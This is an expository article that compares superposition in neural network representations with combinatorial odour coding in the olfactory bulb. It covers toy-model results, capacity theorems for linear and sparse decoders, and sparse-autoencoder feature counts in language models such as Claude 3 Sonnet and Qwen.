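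At larger scale, superposition changes more smoothly as models widen. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of model on 10,000 features, with about 50 active at a time. In narrow models, some features were represented by directions of substantial length, while the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though all the features had the same statistics. As the researchers added dimensions, the represented group grew continuously until it included every feature. At every width they tried, this group contained more features than the model had dimensions. The width needed to represent every feature rises with the number active at once.

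*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves that superposition helps in a close relative of the toy model, which replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. If each feature is active with a very small probability p, the best code without overlaps reduces the error by an amount proportional to pN. With the cube, the best overlapping code reduces it by an amount proportional to pN³. For N = 10, the overlapping code's reduction is 100 times larger, ignoring constants, but this requires more than 1,000 features, each active less than about once in 1,000 inputs.

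### When a single neuron means something

In the toy models described so far, as in word embeddings, individual dimensions have no meaning, because rotating all the feature directions together leaves the output unchanged. Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis if something in the network's design makes its individual dimensions special. Usually this is a nonlinear function applied to each dimension separately, because a rotation before the function would change the result.

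A language model's feed-forward layers have a privileged basis, but its residual stream, the activations to which each layer adds its output, does not. By this standard, the glomeruli are also a privileged basis, since each has its own threshold and maximum response.

A privileged basis lets features line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. Elhage's team also put a ReLU on the compressed layer and trained models with ten features and five neurons. They trained 1,000 models at each level of sparsity and examined the best. When features were active at least half the time, each neuron stood for one feature. With sparser features, some neurons stood for more than one. Once features were active 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

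That last arrangement closely resembles a glomerular code with w = 2, but it formed under artificial conditions. The second ReLU does nothing useful in this model, and training bypasses it whenever possible, for example by setting biases that keep the neurons in the range where a ReLU has no effect.

Another experiment avoided the problem by requiring the network to compute each feature's absolute value, which needs the ReLU. The natural method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. The model had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features by that method. Each neuron served one feature when features were dense, but every neuron served many when each feature was active in only one of 1,000 inputs. Networks can therefore compute with features in superposition as well as store them, at least for this simple function.

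### What counts as superposition

Elhage and colleagues defined a representation as superposed if the matrix AᵀA has no inverse. Taken literally, this definition includes a network that drops its extra features, because a direction of length zero also leaves AᵀA without an inverse.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a stricter definition, which Shi and colleagues adopt. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

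- Every feature in the set has a direction that is not perpendicular to that of at least one other feature in the set.
- A single decoder can recover every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance.

The second condition matters because overlap alone is easy to achieve. A thousand random directions in two dimensions overlap heavily, but no decoder could recover a thousand varied features from two numbers with any realistic precision.

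Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear if a linear decoder is good enough, and non-linear otherwise. With a tolerance of 0.1, the two features in one dimension are in non-linear superposition when p is at most 1/11, or about 9%. Linear superposition can occur when features are correlated, because interference from one feature can then help to reconstruct another.

Researchers often test for a feature by training a linear decoder, called a probe, on the network's activations. As Shi and colleagues point out, a poor score from a linear probe does not show that the feature is missing. In the two-feature example, the probe explains only half the variance of a feature that a ReLU recovers almost perfectly.

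Even the stricter definition does not require a layer to have more features than dimensions, since two features can overlap in a layer with enough dimensions to keep them separate. Shi and colleagues therefore also count the recoverable features per dimension. In the two-feature example, this count is two if any decoder is allowed and zero if only linear decoders are, for any tolerance below one half.

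### Why polysemantic neurons are not enough

Interpretability researchers proposed superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic for other reasons too. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. The first feature adds 0.71 to both neurons, and the second adds 0.71 to the first neuron and subtracts 0.71 from the second. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The two feature directions are perpendicular, though, so a 45-degree rotation gives each feature its own axis without losing any information.

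*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats this kind of rotation and non-perpendicular feature directions as separate causes of polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues describe a third cause, which Lecomte and colleagues studied in 2024. A network's random starting weights can place two features on the same neuron. If training favours sparse activity, the features may stay there even when the layer has enough neurons to give each its own.

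*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a layer in superposition, which represents more features than it has neurons, must have some polysemantic neurons. These need not form a combinatorial code. In the paper's example, 100 neurons represent 200 features, with each neuron representing one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. This is superposition, but each feature is represented by only one neuron.

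Showing superposition in a real network is much harder than finding neurons that respond to several features, because researchers need to know the feature directions and how well they can recover the features.

### Composition and superposition

Neuroscientists had long used the word "distributed" for codes that spread information over many neurons. Olah (2023), one of the toy-model researchers, argues in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, that this word covers two different strategies. Olah uses an example that Simon Thorpe published in 1989, in which neurons that are either on or off represent shapes in different colours. Four shapes and four colours make 16 coloured shapes.

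A local code for four shapes in four colours needs 16 neurons, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a green square switches on the "green" and "square" neurons. A dense code needs only four, because four on/off neurons have 16 possible patterns, one for each coloured shape. Olah calls this maximal superposition.

The compositional and dense codes both save neurons, but they have different drawbacks. With the compositional code, a later neuron can easily respond to everything green, including new green shapes. However, a red circle with a blue square switches on the same four neurons as a blue circle with a red square. In the dense code, most colours and shapes can't be read from a single neuron or a simple weighted sum, and showing two objects at once produces a jumbled pattern. The local code avoids these problems but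 needs the most neurons.

Olah mainly argues that composition and superposition use the same limited set of patterns, so more of one leaves fewer patterns for the other. N on/off channels have 2^N patterns. If items can occur in any combination, M items need 2^M patterns, so M cannot exceed N. If only one item occurs at a time, each needs one pattern, and M can be almost 2^N.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If up to two of M items can occur together, the code needs one pattern for no items, M for single items and M(M − 1)/2 for pairs. Ten channels have 1,024 patterns, enough for at most 44 items.

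| Items that can occur together | Largest possible number of items (10 on/off channels) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,023 |
| Up to 2 | 44 |
| Up to 3 | 18 |
| Any number | 10 |

These upper limits come from counting alone, and a code that a simple decoder can read may hold fewer items. Still, most of the room for superposition disappears once two items can occur together.

A code can also mix the strategies. In another of Thorpe's examples, each colour and each shape corresponds to a combination of neurons. Neurons A and B together represent "green", for instance, and D and E together represent "square". The colours are in superposition with one another, as are the shapes, but any colour can still combine with any shape. This works because an object has only one colour and one shape, so many combinations of features never occur.

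### Which kind of code the nose has

If the items being represented are odorants, the glomerular code is superposed. With 350 receptor types, at most 350 odorants could activate entirely separate sets of glomeruli, so overlap is unavoidable. A good decoder could also recover the components of a small mixture from the code, as superposition requires, though people can name only three or four components.

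The overlaps differ in sign from those in the toy models. Two odorants that share a glomerulus usually both excite it, so their interference is positive. Opposite pairs, which are common in the toy models, would require one odorant to suppress what another excites. Some odorants do reduce the firing of some neurons, but the interference in a nose is mostly positive, and thresholds are needed to deal with it.

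The other possibility is that the items are molecular properties, such as an acid group or a chain of six carbon atoms. Each glomerulus might then detect a property, and an odorant would be a combination of properties, just as a green square combines "green" and "square". This would make the code compositional and explain how an animal can judge an unfamiliar molecule from its resemblance to familiar ones.

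The best recent evidence for this reading comes from Milićević, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley fields reveal mosaic chemotopic organization in the mouse olfactory bulb*. They imaged 108 to 132 glomeruli in each of four olfactory bulbs, from three mice, while presenting 59 odorants. For each glomerulus, they trained a model to predict from an odorant's chemical features whether it would activate that glomerulus. They scored the predictions on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

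Predicting each glomerulus's response from the others' responses to the same odorant scored 0.90, which served as a realistic ceiling. Chemical features scored roughly 0.8, about 70–80% of the way from guessing to this ceiling. Features from a neural network trained on human descriptions of about 6,000 odorants gave similar results. The main patterns in how the glomeruli depended on chemistry matched familiar chemical classes, so the mouse responses alone could have revealed those classes.

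According to *Functional odor map heterogeneity is based on multifaceted glomerular connectivity*, glomeruli in one part of the olfactory bulb of *Xenopus* frog tadpoles respond mainly to the structure of one or two amino acids, but also have many weaker responses. *Wider Than the Sky* compares odorant receptors to colour receptors because both have graded sensitivity, odorant receptors to chemical features and colour receptors to wavelengths. But it argues against treating the glomeruli as a simple map of the stimulus.

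Researchers have also disagreed about whether glomeruli for similar molecules lie near one another. *Computational exploration of molecular receptive fields in the olfactory bulb* reports this disagreement and cites a review by Mori and colleagues that found clusters of glomeruli for particular molecular features. Milićević and colleagues cite studies that found no systematic representation of common chemical features, but they found a weak, patchy map themselves. They suggest that the choice of features may explain the disagreement. The compositional reading doesn't require a map, because glomeruli could each detect a property and still be scattered at random.

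The prediction results support composition less strongly than they appear to. A receptor responds to molecules that fit it, so chemistry should predict its responses whichever kind of code the nose uses. The models' success shows that similar molecules tend to have similar codewords, but not that each glomerulus stands for one property, because the models could combine many features to predict one glomerulus. The sample was also small, with five or fewer odorants in most chemical classes.

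Mixtures would provide a sharper test. If one set of glomeruli detected the chemical group and another detected carbon chain length, a six-carbon acid mixed with an eight-carbon alcohol would activate the same glomeruli as an eight-carbon acid mixed with a six-carbon alcohol. The red circle and blue square are confused with a blue circle and red square for the same reason. If the two odour mixtures activate different glomeruli, some receptors must respond to particular combinations of group and length.

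The evidence best fits a mixed code, in which most glomeruli respond to several related structures and most structures activate several glomeruli. For identifying which odorants are in the air, though, the code is superposed, because there are many more odorants than channels and each odorant's pattern overlaps with others.

### How often items occur together

Elhage and colleagues say their work differs from the neuroscience they had read by treating the chance of features occurring together as central. A brain area that only ever has to represent one item at a time can tolerate extreme superposition. Their example is reaching for one of several targets that are too far apart to touch at once. Neurons that detect fine and coarse visual patterns should have little or no superposition, because visual noise contains patterns of every scale at once.

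Zwicker and colleagues' theory of ideal receptor arrays, from six years earlier, is an exception to this contrast. It gives every odorant its own probability of being present and every pair of odorants a correlation. Keeping receptors uncorrelated favours having each odorant activate only one receptor type. But if odours are mixtures of only a few odorants, receptors that each respond to so few odorants would be inactive too often, so each odorant has to activate several types.

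With 300 receptor types, the formula implies that an odorant should activate about seven types if natural odours have 30 components, and about 21 if they have 10. The true optimum for small mixtures is somewhat lower, because heavily overlapping receptors become correlated. The toy models showed the same trend, as features that were less often active together overlapped more.

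## How far the capacity argument carries over

The same capacity argument applies to noses and networks. If codewords can overlap, their number can grow exponentially with the number of channels. In the nose, this holds for single odorants but much less well for mixtures. For networks, several recent theorems give the number of dimensions needed when many features are active together. That number depends mainly on the decoder and on whether it must work for every combination of features or only for most of them.

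### Why so many directions fit

If each feature has a random direction whose N entries are each +1/√N or −1/√N, every direction has length one. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of N terms, each +1/N or −1/N. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1/√N in size. The probability that the total exceeds a fixed tolerance μ in size is at most 2e^(−Nμ²/2), which shrinks exponentially as N grows.

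M directions form about M²/2 pairs, so fewer than M²e^(−Nμ²/2) pairs are expected to overlap by more than μ. If M²e^(−Nμ²/2) is below one, at least one choice of directions has no such pair. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses this standard argument, which shows that about e^(Nμ²/4) directions fit in N dimensions. With μ = 0.1, about 5,530 dimensions can hold a million directions, with every pair between 84 and 96 degrees apart. Doubling N squares the number of directions, to a trillion.

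Even if every two feature directions are nearly perpendicular, a decoder may not be able to read several features at once. For example, eleven directions can be spread evenly in ten dimensions so that every two have a dot product of −0.1. They are nearly perpendicular, but if all eleven features are equally active, their vectors sum to zero, just as three equal vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane do.

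Small overlaps also add up. If 50 active features each overlap with an absent one by 0.1 in the same direction, the readout for the absent feature is 5, five times its value if that feature alone were present.

### Reading every combination

Suppose that one fixed linear map must read every feature to within a tolerance ε, whichever k features are active. A simple solution is to keep every overlap below ε/k, so that k of them cannot add up to more than ε. Because the number of dimensions grows as 1/μ², this takes on the order of k² log M dimensions. ("On the order of" means up to a constant factor.)

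Garg and colleagues prove that N must be at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(M/k), so no linear map can do much better. Their proof uses an M-by-M table of how strongly each feature's readout responds to each feature. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the table's rank is at most N because all the information passes through N dimensions. But a table with such a diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have a high rank, so if N is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes. Counting these pairs shows that some readout responds to at least 2k other features with a strength of more than ε/k each. At least k of them push the readout in the same direction, and activating those k together causes an error larger than ε.

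The proof also covers decoders that read a feature along a different direction from the one used to store it. Suppose "cat" is stored along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.8, 0.6), two directions that overlap heavily. The readout (1, −1.33) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", so "happy" doesn't interfere with reading "cat". Each readout must be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, but the features' own directions can be close to one another.

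Adding a bias and a ReLU does not avoid the k² either, even if features are only on or off. A ReLU never reverses the order of its inputs, so if no threshold on the linear readout separates "present" from "absent", the ReLU cannot separate them either.

For on/off features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact condition for when a bias can separate present features from absent ones. An absent feature's reading is highest when the k features with the largest positive overlaps with it are active. A present feature's reading is lowest when the k − 1 features with the largest negative overlaps are also active. A bias can work only if the highest absent reading is below the lowest present one. In an equiangular tight frame, the best-spread arrangement, every overlap has the same size, about 1/√N when M is much larger than N. The condition becomes (2k − 1)/√N < 1, so k can be about half of √N.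 For random directions, some pairs overlap more than others, and the guaranteed k falls to the order of √(N/log M). But N dimensions can hold at most N(N + 1)/2 equiangular directions, so M cannot grow exponentially with N in the best-spread arrangement.

Superimposed codes for the OR rule also need a length that grows as k² to guarantee that every mixture of k items can be decoded, because the worst mixture consists of the items whose combined codes most resemble the code of an absent item.

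### Reading almost every combination

Most combinations are far less harmful. When the directions are random, the k errors in a readout have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum is typically √(k/N) in size. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves that, without noise, all M readouts are within ε of the correct values with probability at least 1 − δ if

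N ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ).

This holds for any set of k features chosen without regard to their directions. The number of dimensions needed now grows with k instead of k².

With a million features, 50 active at once, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 0.01, 2k/ε² is 400 and ln(2M/δ) is 19.1. So about 7,645 dimensions are enough, which is about 131 features per dimension. The typical interference is 0.08, about a sixth of the tolerance.

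Some combinations still fail badly. In 7,645 dimensions, if the 50 features that overlap most with an absent feature were all present, they would give it a reading of about 2.4, well above the 1 it should have when present. But very few of the roughly 10^235 possible sets of 50 from a million features are this harmful.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same scaling for on/off features read through a ReLU. If each feature switches on independently and the directions are spread evenly enough, k can be on the order of N/log M.

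Vompa's formula is cautious, as guarantees usually are. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculate where reading on/off features actually starts to fail, for random directions and large k and M. The highest of the M − k absent readings is about √(2 ln(M − k)) times the typical interference. The lowest of the k present readings falls short of 1 by about √(2 ln k) times the interference. A single threshold fits between them if N is larger than

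k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(M − k)))².

For 50 features out of a million, this is about 3,200. The best threshold is about 0.65 rather than 0.5 because there are 999,950 absent features that could read too high and only 50 present ones that could read too low.

Sparse optimisation needs even fewer dimensions than a linear readout. In a linear readout, all the other active features act as noise. Sparse optimisation involves finding one short list of features that accounts for all N activations, including the interference. This can work because two different lists of k features differ in at most 2k places. If A never maps a nonzero list with 2k or fewer nonzero entries to zero, no two lists of k features give the same activations. With suitably random directions, N on the order of k log(M/k) is enough to recover every combination of k features. For typical combinations of features with positive strengths,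 Li and colleagues cite a figure of about 2k ln(M/k).

The table compares these requirements for the network example and for a nose-sized problem, 10 odorants out of 10,000.

| Decoder and standard | 50 of 1,000,000 | 10 of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear map, within 0.5 for every combination (random directions) | 553,000 | 14,700 |
| Linear map, within 0.5 with 99% probability | 7,645 | 1,160 |
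| Linear map with a threshold, on/off features, most combinations | 3,200 | 410 |
| Sparse optimisation, most combinations | 1,000 | 140 |

The first two rows give sufficient numbers, and the last two give estimates that become accurate only when k is large. The top right entry is not useful, because 10,000 dimensions would be enough to give each odorant its own dimension.

### Why the odour figures look better

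In the earlier calculation for the nose, 350 glomeruli were enough to identify ten odorants out of 10,000, with an average of 0.003 false positives. Vompa's formula gives 1,160 dimensions for the same numbers of items, but the two calculations use different criteria for success.

Vompa sets an upper limit on the error in any readout, whether the error makes an absent feature look present or hides one that is there. The limit holds for features of any strength between −1 and 1. The odour calculation counts only false positives, because misses cannot occur under the OR rule. Its decoder does not estimate concentrations.

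Judging a code by its expected number of errors can be strict, since an average of 0.003 false positives per mixture means that at least 99.7% of mixtures have none. But a code can make no errors on almost every input and still have a huge average. Li and colleagues give an example in which a threshold layer computes the AND of every pair of features, with about 10^192 features in total. All 4,096 simulated trials were free of errors, but the expected number of errors was 2.8 × 10^19, because very rare trials produce an enormous number of them. For reading single features, a low average and almost always having no errors require the same number of dimensions to a first approximation.

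### Trading features for simultaneous features

With N fixed at 7,645 dimensions, the maximum number of features the space can hold falls as more of them are active at once. The table gives this maximum, with the same tolerance and failure probability for the guarantee as before.

| Active at once (k) | Guaranteed by Vompa's formula | Estimated from Li and colleagues' formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
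| 10 | 10^39 | 10^141 |
| 25 | 2 × 10^14 | 10^48 |
| 50 | 1 million | 10^20 |
| 100 | 71 | 12 million |

The columns differ so much because M depends exponentially on N/k, so a modest difference in the constants makes an enormous difference to M. At k = 100, Vompa's guarantee covers fewer features than there are dimensions, so storing features without any overlap would do better. Any claim that a layer "can store exponentially many features" therefore means little without a value for k.

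### Adding up or switching on

A channel that adds its inputs keeps information that the OR rule discards. If the codewords have no negative entries and there is no noise, a decoder can still recover the OR output from the sums by treating every reading above zero as "on".

A simple linear readout may still do worse than the AND decoder. Suppose the N = 350 glomeruli add their inputs and each odorant activates exactly w of them at random. A readout neuron gives positive weight to its odorant's glomeruli and a small negative weight to the rest to cancel the average background. Each other odorant present then shifts the neuron's reading by about 1/√N, whatever w is.

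With w = 35 and ten odorants, this readout makes roughly one error per mixture even at its best threshold, compared with 0.003 for the AND decoder. It makes more errors because a glomerulus shared by three of the odorants has a value of 3, which can make up for silent glomeruli elsewhere in an absent odorant's codeword. The AND decoder rejects any odorant whose codeword includes a silent glomerulus.

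With w = 115, the linear readout becomes the more accurate of the two. It makes about half an error per mixture, while under the OR rule about 1,150 absent odorants look present. The conclusion that codewords should be small enough to leave half the channels silent therefore does not carry over to codes that add, where a small k still matters but a small w does not.

Network directions also have negative entries, so interference can hide a feature that is present as well as make an absent one look active.

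The two codes also fail differently as k grows, because OR channels saturate and a sum does not. Doubling k raises the typical interference in the sum by only 41%, and doubling N brings it back down. Many networks rescale their activations to a fixed length, but Vompa points out that this shrinks the signal and the interference by the same factor.

### On/off channels and on/off features

In the on/off model of the nose, the channels are on or off but the odorants can have any concentration, whereas in the on/off theorems for networks, the features are on or off but the dimensions can take any value.

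Specifying which 50 of a million features are active takes 783 bits, so it needs at least 783 on/off channels. A dimension that can take any value can carry unlimited bits unless its precision is limited. Shi and colleagues give a maximum of N log2(1 + 2R/δ) bits for N dimensions that each range from −R to R in distinguishable steps of δ. With 256 levels per dimension, or 8 bits, the same 50 features need at least 98 dimensions. The 7,645 dimensions in Vompa's example could carry about 61,000 bits at that precision, nearly 80 times the 783 required. The extra dimensions make the features easy to read in one step.

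On/off features are easier to read because each one has full strength whenever it is present. If strengths can vary, a feature at strength 0.05 can't be distinguished from typical interference of 0.08. The linear readout still estimates the feature's strength with bounded error, but that estimate isn't enough to determine whether the feature is present. The theorems for on/off features therefore give little information about weak features, just as a count of active glomeruli gives little information about odorants near their thresholds.

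A summed code with a linear readout tolerates faulty channels better than an AND decoder does, although it may need more channels. If one glomerulus out of 25 is blocked, the AND decoder misses the odorant, but a linear reading falls by only about 4%.

The variances of noise and interference add, so both count towards the total that the formula allows. Suppose that noise of constant size affects each reading in the example. If noise accounts for half of the allowed variance, interference may use only the other half, and N has to double to about 15,300. If noise accounts for all of it, extra dimensions do not help. Vompa proves that the permissible noise falls as 1/√(log M) as the repertoire grows. For a failure probability of 0.01, going from a thousand features to a million reduces it by only about a fifth.

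The general trade-off holds despite all these changes, although the detailed numbers do not carry over. Both codes can represent a large repertoire with relatively few units, but they need many more to represent a large number of items at once, and far more to guarantee success for every combination than to succeed on most. These results also assume random codewords and unrelated items, which is optimistic for both systems. Odorants in a mixture are often chemically similar and therefore activate some of the same receptors, and features that occur together in a text are often related too.

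### When the repertoire grows

Exponential growth in M assumes that k, the number of features active at once, stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if each feature is active with a fixed probability p, because k is then about pM and grows with M. Substituting k = pM into k log(M/k) gives pM log(1/p), which is proportional to M. The largest possible M is therefore proportional to N, even for a decoder that uses sparse optimisation.

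The multiple can still be large. With the estimate 2k ln(M/k), M can be about

N/(2p ln(1/p)).

This is about 72 features per dimension if each is active once in a thousand inputs, and about 540 if each is active once in ten thousand. Even so, doubling the number of features at the same activation rate requires twice as many dimensions.

To do better, a network would have to add features that are rarer than the ones it already has. This is plausible for language. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. Suppose the most common feature is always active, the second most common is active half the time, the third a third of the time, and so on. With a million features, about 14 would then be active at once on average, and doubling the number of features would raise that average by only 0.7. The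 true frequencies in a trained network have to be measured.

A fixed k is more natural for a nose, because the number of odorants in the air depends on the surroundings, not on how many volatile molecules exist. A chemist who makes a new odorant raises M by one without making any natural mixture more complex.

### Storing features and computing with them

A network must also use its features to compute new ones, such as "French recipe" from "French" and "recipe". Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing new features takes far more neurons than storing them. They consider networks that compute M′ new features, each the AND of two existing ones, with both the inputs and the outputs in superposition.

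Their lower bound comes from counting weights. With suitable weights, the same architecture must be able to compute any list of M′ such pairs in any order. There are M′! possible orders, so the weights must hold about M′ log2 M′ bits to specify one. A few layers of N neurons have on the order of N² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, N must be at least on the order of √(M′ log M′). The bound holds even when only two input features are active at a time and the network may make some errors.

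N neurons can compute at most on the order of N²/log N features. For N = 7,645, this is about 6.5 million, ignoring constants, whereas the same number of dimensions could store 10^39 features if only ten were active at once. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to the limit, computing M′ features with on the order of √M′ log M′ neurons.

Shi and colleagues stress that the lower bound applies to an architecture that can be set up for any task in the family. A network built for one particular task may need less than the bound. For example, they describe a construction that makes the ANDs of all pairs of M features (about M²/2 pairs) readable with a width of roughly √M, ignoring logarithmic factors.

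Computing the AND of every pair of features takes far more units than dimensions. By Li and colleagues' formula, a random code for a million features, with 50 active, needs about 9,300 dimensions for threshold units to compute all the ANDs, compared with 3,200 for reading single features. But each pair needs its own unit, and there are 500 billion pairs. Zhang and Sharpee's odour decoder also has a separate unit for each output, though on a smaller scale, with one readout neuron per odorant. A network layer with fewer neurons than features can't give each result its own neuron, so it has to keep its results in superposition as well as its inputs.

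Small networks can learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on how training penalises errors. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes networks trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features using 50 neurons. When training minimised the squared error, the network computed the ReLU perfectly for half of the features and left out the rest. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the network learned all 100 about equally well. The best alternative without superposition had about 26 times as much fourth-power error.

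According to Shi and colleagues, each feature in the second network uses five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron helps represent 10 to 12 features. This closely resembles a glomerular code with N = 50 and w between 5 and 7. Sharing neurons makes the network somewhat less accurate, since its outputs increase only about 0.81 times as fast as they should.

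## What has been measured in trained networks

The capacity theorems take as given the number of features M, the number k active at once, and the overlaps between feature directions. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so researchers have to estimate all three. Most of the estimates come from sparse autoencoders and depend partly on the researchers' choices.

### How a sparse autoencoder counts features

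A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite another model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a list of activations x, its encoder gives each dictionary entry a strength

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i),

and its decoder rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = c + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Here d_i is the feature direction and e_i is the direction used to read the feature, which may differ from d_i. The constants b_i and c are biases. Training adjusts all of these to minimise, on average over many tokens,

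|x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i |d_i|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so most strengths end up at zero. Without the factor |d_i|, the autoencoder could avoid that penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

Researchers choose the dictionary's size before training, so it is not a measurement of M. The average number of active entries per token is an estimate of k, but a larger λ lowers this average. Variance explained is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It would be zero for an autoencoder that always output the average activation. Some entries never activate in a large sample of text and are called dead.

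The encoder is a linear readout with a threshold, so it can only find features that such a readout can separate from the interference. It would miss a feature that only sparse optimisation could recover. The entries it finds may not be the model's own features, which is a separate problem.

### From one million entries to 34 million

Early sparse autoencoders worked on small language models, and it was unclear whether the method would scale. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from halfway through the model.

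| Dictionary size | Dead entries | Entries in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

In each dictionary, fewer than 300 entries were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Many responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the team had trained the dictionaries only on text.

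The number of entries in use grew elevenfold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, while the number active on each token stayed below 300. An average entry in use was therefore active on at most one token in 3,400 in the smallest dictionary and one in 39,000 in the largest. The theory requires this pattern if M is to grow much faster than N, because each new feature has to be rarer than the old ones. But the team trained all three dictionaries with the same penalty λ, which would limit the number of active entries however the model represented features.

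Templeton and colleagues also found that a dictionary must be larger to have entries for rarer concepts. The method can easily miss the rarest ones, since the team counted an entry as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. An entry for a person mentioned once in 100 million tokens would probably look dead. Most dead entries are more likely to be failures of training, though, and the team expected better procedures to reduce their number.

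Over the range the team tested, the training loss kept falling as a power law as they used more computing power, and the best dictionary size kept rising, so these results do not point to a final value of M. Outsiders also cannot work out the number of features per dimension, because Anthropic did not publish the model's size.

### Smaller dictionaries with more detail

Several dictionaries from 2026 are much smaller, but they come from open models. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Each dictionary for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters, contains about 16,000 or 65,000 entries. The "millions" in the title is presumably the total across many layers and three places within each layer.

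Their autoencoders use a newer function, JumpReLU, which sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The penalty applies to the number of active entries instead of their total strength. He and colleagues set a target of 80 or 160 active entries, so they chose k in advance. Moving from 80 to 160 made little difference to the variance explained, but it did help when the reconstruction replaced the original activations in the model. This suggests that some of what the sparser version lost was small but useful to the model.

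For the outputs of the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the larger dictionary recovered the model's performance less reliably than the smaller one. He and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary split stable features into finer, less consistent ones. If so, some of the growth in feature counts comes from dividing features that a smaller dictionary had already found.

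The variance explained also depends heavily on the layer. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, on its test prompts, dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. Short sums of dictionary directions therefore captured less than half of the variance at layer 22.

At the other extreme, *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) describes dictionaries for Qwen2.5-7B that explained more than 99% of the variance. They had 114,688 entries for 3,584 dimensions, with between 219 and 301 active on average. But each was trained on only 2,000 examples of a spatial reasoning task, containing at most 420,000 tokens, or fewer than four per entry. Activations from such uniform text are much easier to reconstruct than those from general text, so the 99% can't be compared with the 65% for Claude.

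### Whether the features fit

The Qwen2.5-7B figures are still useful because they include the number of dimensions. If N = 3,584, M = 114,688 and k = 288 (the average for one of the English tasks), there are about 8 active features for every 100 dimensions. Ten odorants on 350 glomeruli make about 3 for every 100 glomeruli, so by this measure the network is more crowded than the nose.

If the directions were random and all active features equally strong, the typical interference in one reading would be √(288/3,584), or 0.28. The highest reading among the absent features would be about 1.4, above the 1 expected from a present feature. According to the last section's estimate for on/off features, a linear readout with a threshold would need about 19,000 dimensions. Sparse optimisation would need about 3,400, so the features would only just fit in the 3,584 available.

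On these assumptions, the active features cannot all be read in one step. The assumption of equal strengths is probably the weakest. If instead one feature has strength 1 and the other 287 have strength 0.2, the typical interference falls to 0.06 and the highest false reading to about 0.27. The strong feature is then easy to read, but the weak ones still cannot be distinguished from false readings.

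I think a real layer most likely looks like this, with a few strong features that are easy to read and many weak ones that are not. That would also help explain why the dictionaries leave so much variance unexplained. But the directions in a trained network are not random either, and a good arrangement of them could make more features readable than this calculation allows.

### How much the directions overlap

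One set of directions in a language model can be found without an autoencoder. The model's last step multiplies the final activations by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is the direction that makes its token more likely. The vocabulary has more than 50,000 tokens and the activations have at most a few thousand dimensions, so the rows must overlap.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured these overlaps in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia) with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Every token had a row of substantial length, so the models had not dropped the rare ones. The researchers scaled the rows to length one, squared the dot product of every pair and averaged the results. The average fell roughly as 1/N as the models got wider, though the data were noisy and the researchers did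 not fit a line.

An average of 1/N means a typical overlap of about 0.03 at 1,000 dimensions and 0.016 at 4,000. Random directions would give the same result. So, nearly, would the best possible arrangement, whose average squared overlap is

(M − N)/(N(M − 1)).

For 50,000 tokens in 4,000 dimensions, this is 0.00023, compared with 0.00025 for random directions. The measurement therefore shows that the rows are spread out, but it can hardly distinguish careful packing from random placement.

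Liu and colleagues used the overlaps to explain a scaling law, the regular fall in a language model's prediction error as the model grows. They trained a version of the 2022 toy model and controlled how much superposition it used. With little superposition, the error came mainly from features the model left out, so how fast it fell with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the model represented every feature and the error came from interference. This error fell as 1/N for a wide range of feature frequencies. The number of features active at once multiplied the error but did not change this rate.

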